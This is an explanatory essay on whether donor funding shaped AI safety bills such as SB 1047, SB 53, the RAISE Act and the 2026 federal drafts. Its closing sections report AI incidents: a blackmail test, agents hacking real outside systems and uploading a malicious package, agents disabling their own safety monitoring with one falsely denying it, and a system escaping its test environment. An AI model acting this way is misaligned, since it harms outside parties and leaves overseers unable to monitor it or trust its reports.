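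The same test applies to TechFreedom, whose supporters, according to InfluenceWatch, include Google and Facebook. Nonprofits do not have to name their donors publicly, so outsiders cannot tell how much either company gave in 2024, if anything. The evidence that TechFreedom had a financial motive is weaker than the evidence that Tallinn paid for the Action Fund's work.

### What funding can prove

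Coefficient Giving has been open about the motive behind the safety grants. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the organization became interested in AI because it saw "a low probability, but a really big outcome." Critics object to this expected-value reasoning. Some donors also have financial interests. Moskovitz invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2021, though he told Politico that any returns would go to philanthropy. Such an investment is not a clear financial reason to support regulation, because a safety law would impose costs on Anthropic too.

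Ball's best argument is that money also buys capacity. Effective-altruist donors paid people to work on AI policy before many others did, which gave those people early access to legislators and a chance to define the problem. Zwetsloot made the related point to Politico that government offices lack their own technical experts. But this advantage did not last. By Ball's own account, academics, investors, startup founders, large technology companies and senior members of Congress had all come out against SB 1047 before its final passage, so legislators who voted for it in August had heard the other side.

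Grant records cannot show whether the bill would have existed without the money. Donors usually fund people who already agree with them, so a grant to Hendrycks does not show that the money changed his views. Without the Action Fund, Wiener might have introduced a vaguer bill, relied on other experts or dropped the idea.

The source of an argument doesn't determine whether it is true. Anyone could check a claim that SB 1047 covered small startups by reading the bill, whoever paid the person making the claim. Funding matters more when a listener has to take an expert's word. A legislator who could not judge the chance of an AI catastrophe had equally good reason to ask who paid the people warning of one and who paid the people predicting that the bill would destroy open-source AI.

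## What votes, endorsements and AI incidents show

If donors manufactured the support for SB 1047 and later bills, that support should be weaker among people with no connection to the donors. Votes, endorsements and polls provide a rough test of this. Critics who use the word "doomer" often also claim that the feared harms are science fiction, and events in 2026 are relevant to that claim.

### Who supported SB 1047

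The California Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024. In August the Assembly passed the amended version 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted it 30 to 9. Opposition had grown, and Representative Nancy Pelosi had joined the large technology companies in opposing the bill, but the final majorities were still at least three to one. The votes show that the bill had support well beyond its co-sponsors, but not that each supporter had thought hard about AI catastrophe, because Democrats dominate both chambers and legislators often defer to a colleague's bill.

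Endorsements did not follow a single pattern either. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the bill, and neither was part of the effective-altruist funding network. The AI researchers Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed it. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, yet in July 2024 the company offered its support only if legislators removed much of the state's power to act before a disaster. In August, after legislators had made some of the changes it wanted, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

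The day after the veto, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that Encode Justice, a co-sponsor of the bill, had recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members to support it. Co-sponsors usually organize outside support like this. Some of the members dismissed catastrophic risk but supported the bill anyway, which Ball attributed to a general dislike of AI. The argument about catastrophe can't have misled people who rejected it. Ball was also kinder to the safety movement than many critics, calling it a long-term friend of anyone who wants technological progress.

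Polls on the bill mostly show how much the wording of a question affects the answers. In August 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, asked Californians about a bill that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. It found 65 percent in favor and 25 percent against. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, warned respondents in its question that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats." It found 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against. Few respondents in either poll probably knew the bill well enough to correct the description they were given.

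### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, extended the criticism of effective-altruist funding from bills to public opinion. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed American distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective-altruist billionaires. He cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk from AI. She calls the movement top-down and traces much of its money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. By her count they have given more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest source.

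Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential and also poses risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognize. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the groups on the map are more fragmented than Sacks suggests. He added that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the billionaires' main concerns. This is a good reply to Sacks, because a successful campaign about extinction should have made people worry about it.

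Weiss-Blatt's own claim is narrower and better supported. A handful of donors pay for much of this work, and some of the money is for messaging. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, cites a $500,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute to the Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk. Her $1 billion figure covers efforts to study the risk as well as to reduce it. Much of that is technical research, so Sacks was wrong to treat the whole sum as a publicity budget.

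His polling evidence is weaker still. He pointed out that 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States. The numbers match a 2024 Ipsos survey that asked whether products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks." Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the American figure had risen by four points since Ipsos's 2022 survey. The gap between the two countries can't show whether it would have risen faster without the donors.

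### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, is a better test of how far the coalition reached. The Senate passed it 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). That vote came before the Assembly's amendments, which mostly weakened the bill. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

CAIS is not on the committee's list of supporters. The co-sponsors were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and a newer group, the Secure AI Project. The list has 56 entries, three of them variants of Encode's name. Roughly a quarter are AI safety groups such as Redwood Research, several of which have ties to effective altruism. The others include the state's labor federation, the service employees' union, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, Oakland Privacy and the University of California. Anthropic also supported the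 bill, praising it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

Supporters got SB 53, a much narrower law than SB 1047. It requires companies with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but sets no standard for what the plan must achieve. It omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, outside audits and ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company spending hundreds of millions on a single model.

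The remaining opponents were trade groups, and TechFreedom is not listed as a supporter or an opponent. The California Chamber of Commerce and two allies asked for an exemption for models that outsiders had substantially modified. TechFreedom had raised much the same concern about SB 1047. The groups also complained that the revenue threshold ignored "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models." That argument may have been tactical, but it treated the risks as real rather than as science fiction.

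New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. That version was tougher than California's SB 53, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The signed law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the same as in SB 1047, while SB 53 generally allows 15 days.

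### The federal drafts of 2026

The safety movement did not unite in support of the most ambitious bill in Congress, the draft Great American AI Act. The draft, the Obernolte-Trahan proposal that Jung doubted would pass, came out in June 2026. It would block state laws for three years, restore outside audits and let a federal agency write detailed rules. A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

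In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, who describes himself as "an AI safety guy," called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that it would do more harm than good as written. He objected to the phrase "specifically regulating," which defines the state laws the draft would block. He expected courts to look at what a state law does in practice, so the draft could block child safety laws that companies can obey only by changing how they train a model. He worried more that the draft would stop states from passing stronger laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks might be greater.

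In July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The six were evenly split between Republicans and Democrats. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, had concerns about the June draft but praised the new version's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces.

| Measure | Kept from SB 1047 | Main changes | Status |
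| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | Safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection, CalCompute | No audits, shutdown duty or release ban; $1 million maximum penalty | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Safety plans, 72-hour incident reports | No audits or shutdown duty; penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
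| Great American AI Act | Safety plans, incident reports, outside audits | No clear duty to fix problems that auditors find; three-year block on state laws | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety plans, incident reports, outside audits | Federally licensed auditors; duties vary with developer size; narrower preemption | In a House committee as of September 2026 |

The federal bills have moved slowly. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven other AI bills, or versions of them, may have gone further, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none had reached the House floor. Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

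His administration had nonetheless begun to treat some of the dangers as real. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Bullock writes that an executive order then set up voluntary government tests of such abilities, and that export controls in June in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw a related model, Fable 5, from public use. Trahan wrote that Mythos was her reason for supporting a federal bill. Mythos seems to have influenced Washington more than years of effective-altruist grants had, though the donors may have helped shape the vocabulary of these debates.

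### What the experts disagree about

Supporters usually answer the science-fiction charge by pointing to experts. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks, both signed CAIS's 2023 statement on extinction. In August 2024 they joined the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig in a letter calling SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Russell's research center at Berkeley began with a large Open Philanthropy grant, so a skeptic could discount his support. Hinton's and Bengio's support is harder to discount, because they were prominent long before this funding began. But LeCun has the same credentials and thinks the fear of extinction is preposterous.

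Li's later work is more useful evidence, because she had opposed SB 1047. After the veto, Newsom appointed her one of three leaders of a working group on frontier models. The group endorsed no bill, but its June 2025 report, which Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* quotes, found growing evidence that AI could help novices with weapons and growing evidence for concerns about loss of control.

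Weiss-Blatt argues that people who predict extinction offer speculative scenarios but no evidence. One of her examples is an Anthropic experiment in which a model blackmailed a fictional employee. She says the researchers went through hundreds of prompts to get that result, so it was misleading to say that the model had learned blackmail on its own. The Assembly committee cited a similar blackmail test in its analysis of SB 53, but acknowledged that such behavior came from research settings and that experts disagree considerably about the danger of rogue AI.

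The committee also said this leaves legislators to choose between acting on limited evidence, which may produce useless rules, and waiting for strong evidence, which may arrive too late. Experts who agree about every experiment so far can still disagree about which mistake would be worse.

### AI agents in real systems

By late 2026 the evidence included real incidents as well as experiments with fictional employees. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks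 recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests.

In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be benign over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

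These incidents show that AI agents can break into real systems and sometimes do so when a careful person would have stopped to check. SB 1047's definition of critical harm included cyberattacks and serious crimes by models acting with little human oversight, and those categories can no longer be called imaginary. However, the companies described nothing close to mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

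Extinction would require much more. An AI system would have to pursue a harmful goal for a long time, hide it or defeat attempts to stop it, and gain the means to kill people everywhere. In Anthropic's four cases, the models were doing the hacking that testers had asked for, but against the wrong targets, and a correctly configured test would have prevented it. The false denial at OpenAI is closer to what people like Hinton fear, but it involved one agent and one task. People who expect catastrophe and people who think of AI as powerful, unreliable software would both have predicted incidents like these, so the incidents give little reason to favor either view.

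AI incidents have given legislators a more practical argument. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement released by Rep. Lori Trahan that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's test environment that week, and that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors." SB 53 requires a report when a model escapes control and causes death or injury, or deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An incident that hurts nobody could fall outside both categories. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident, as summarized by Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), includes loss of control without mentioning injury.
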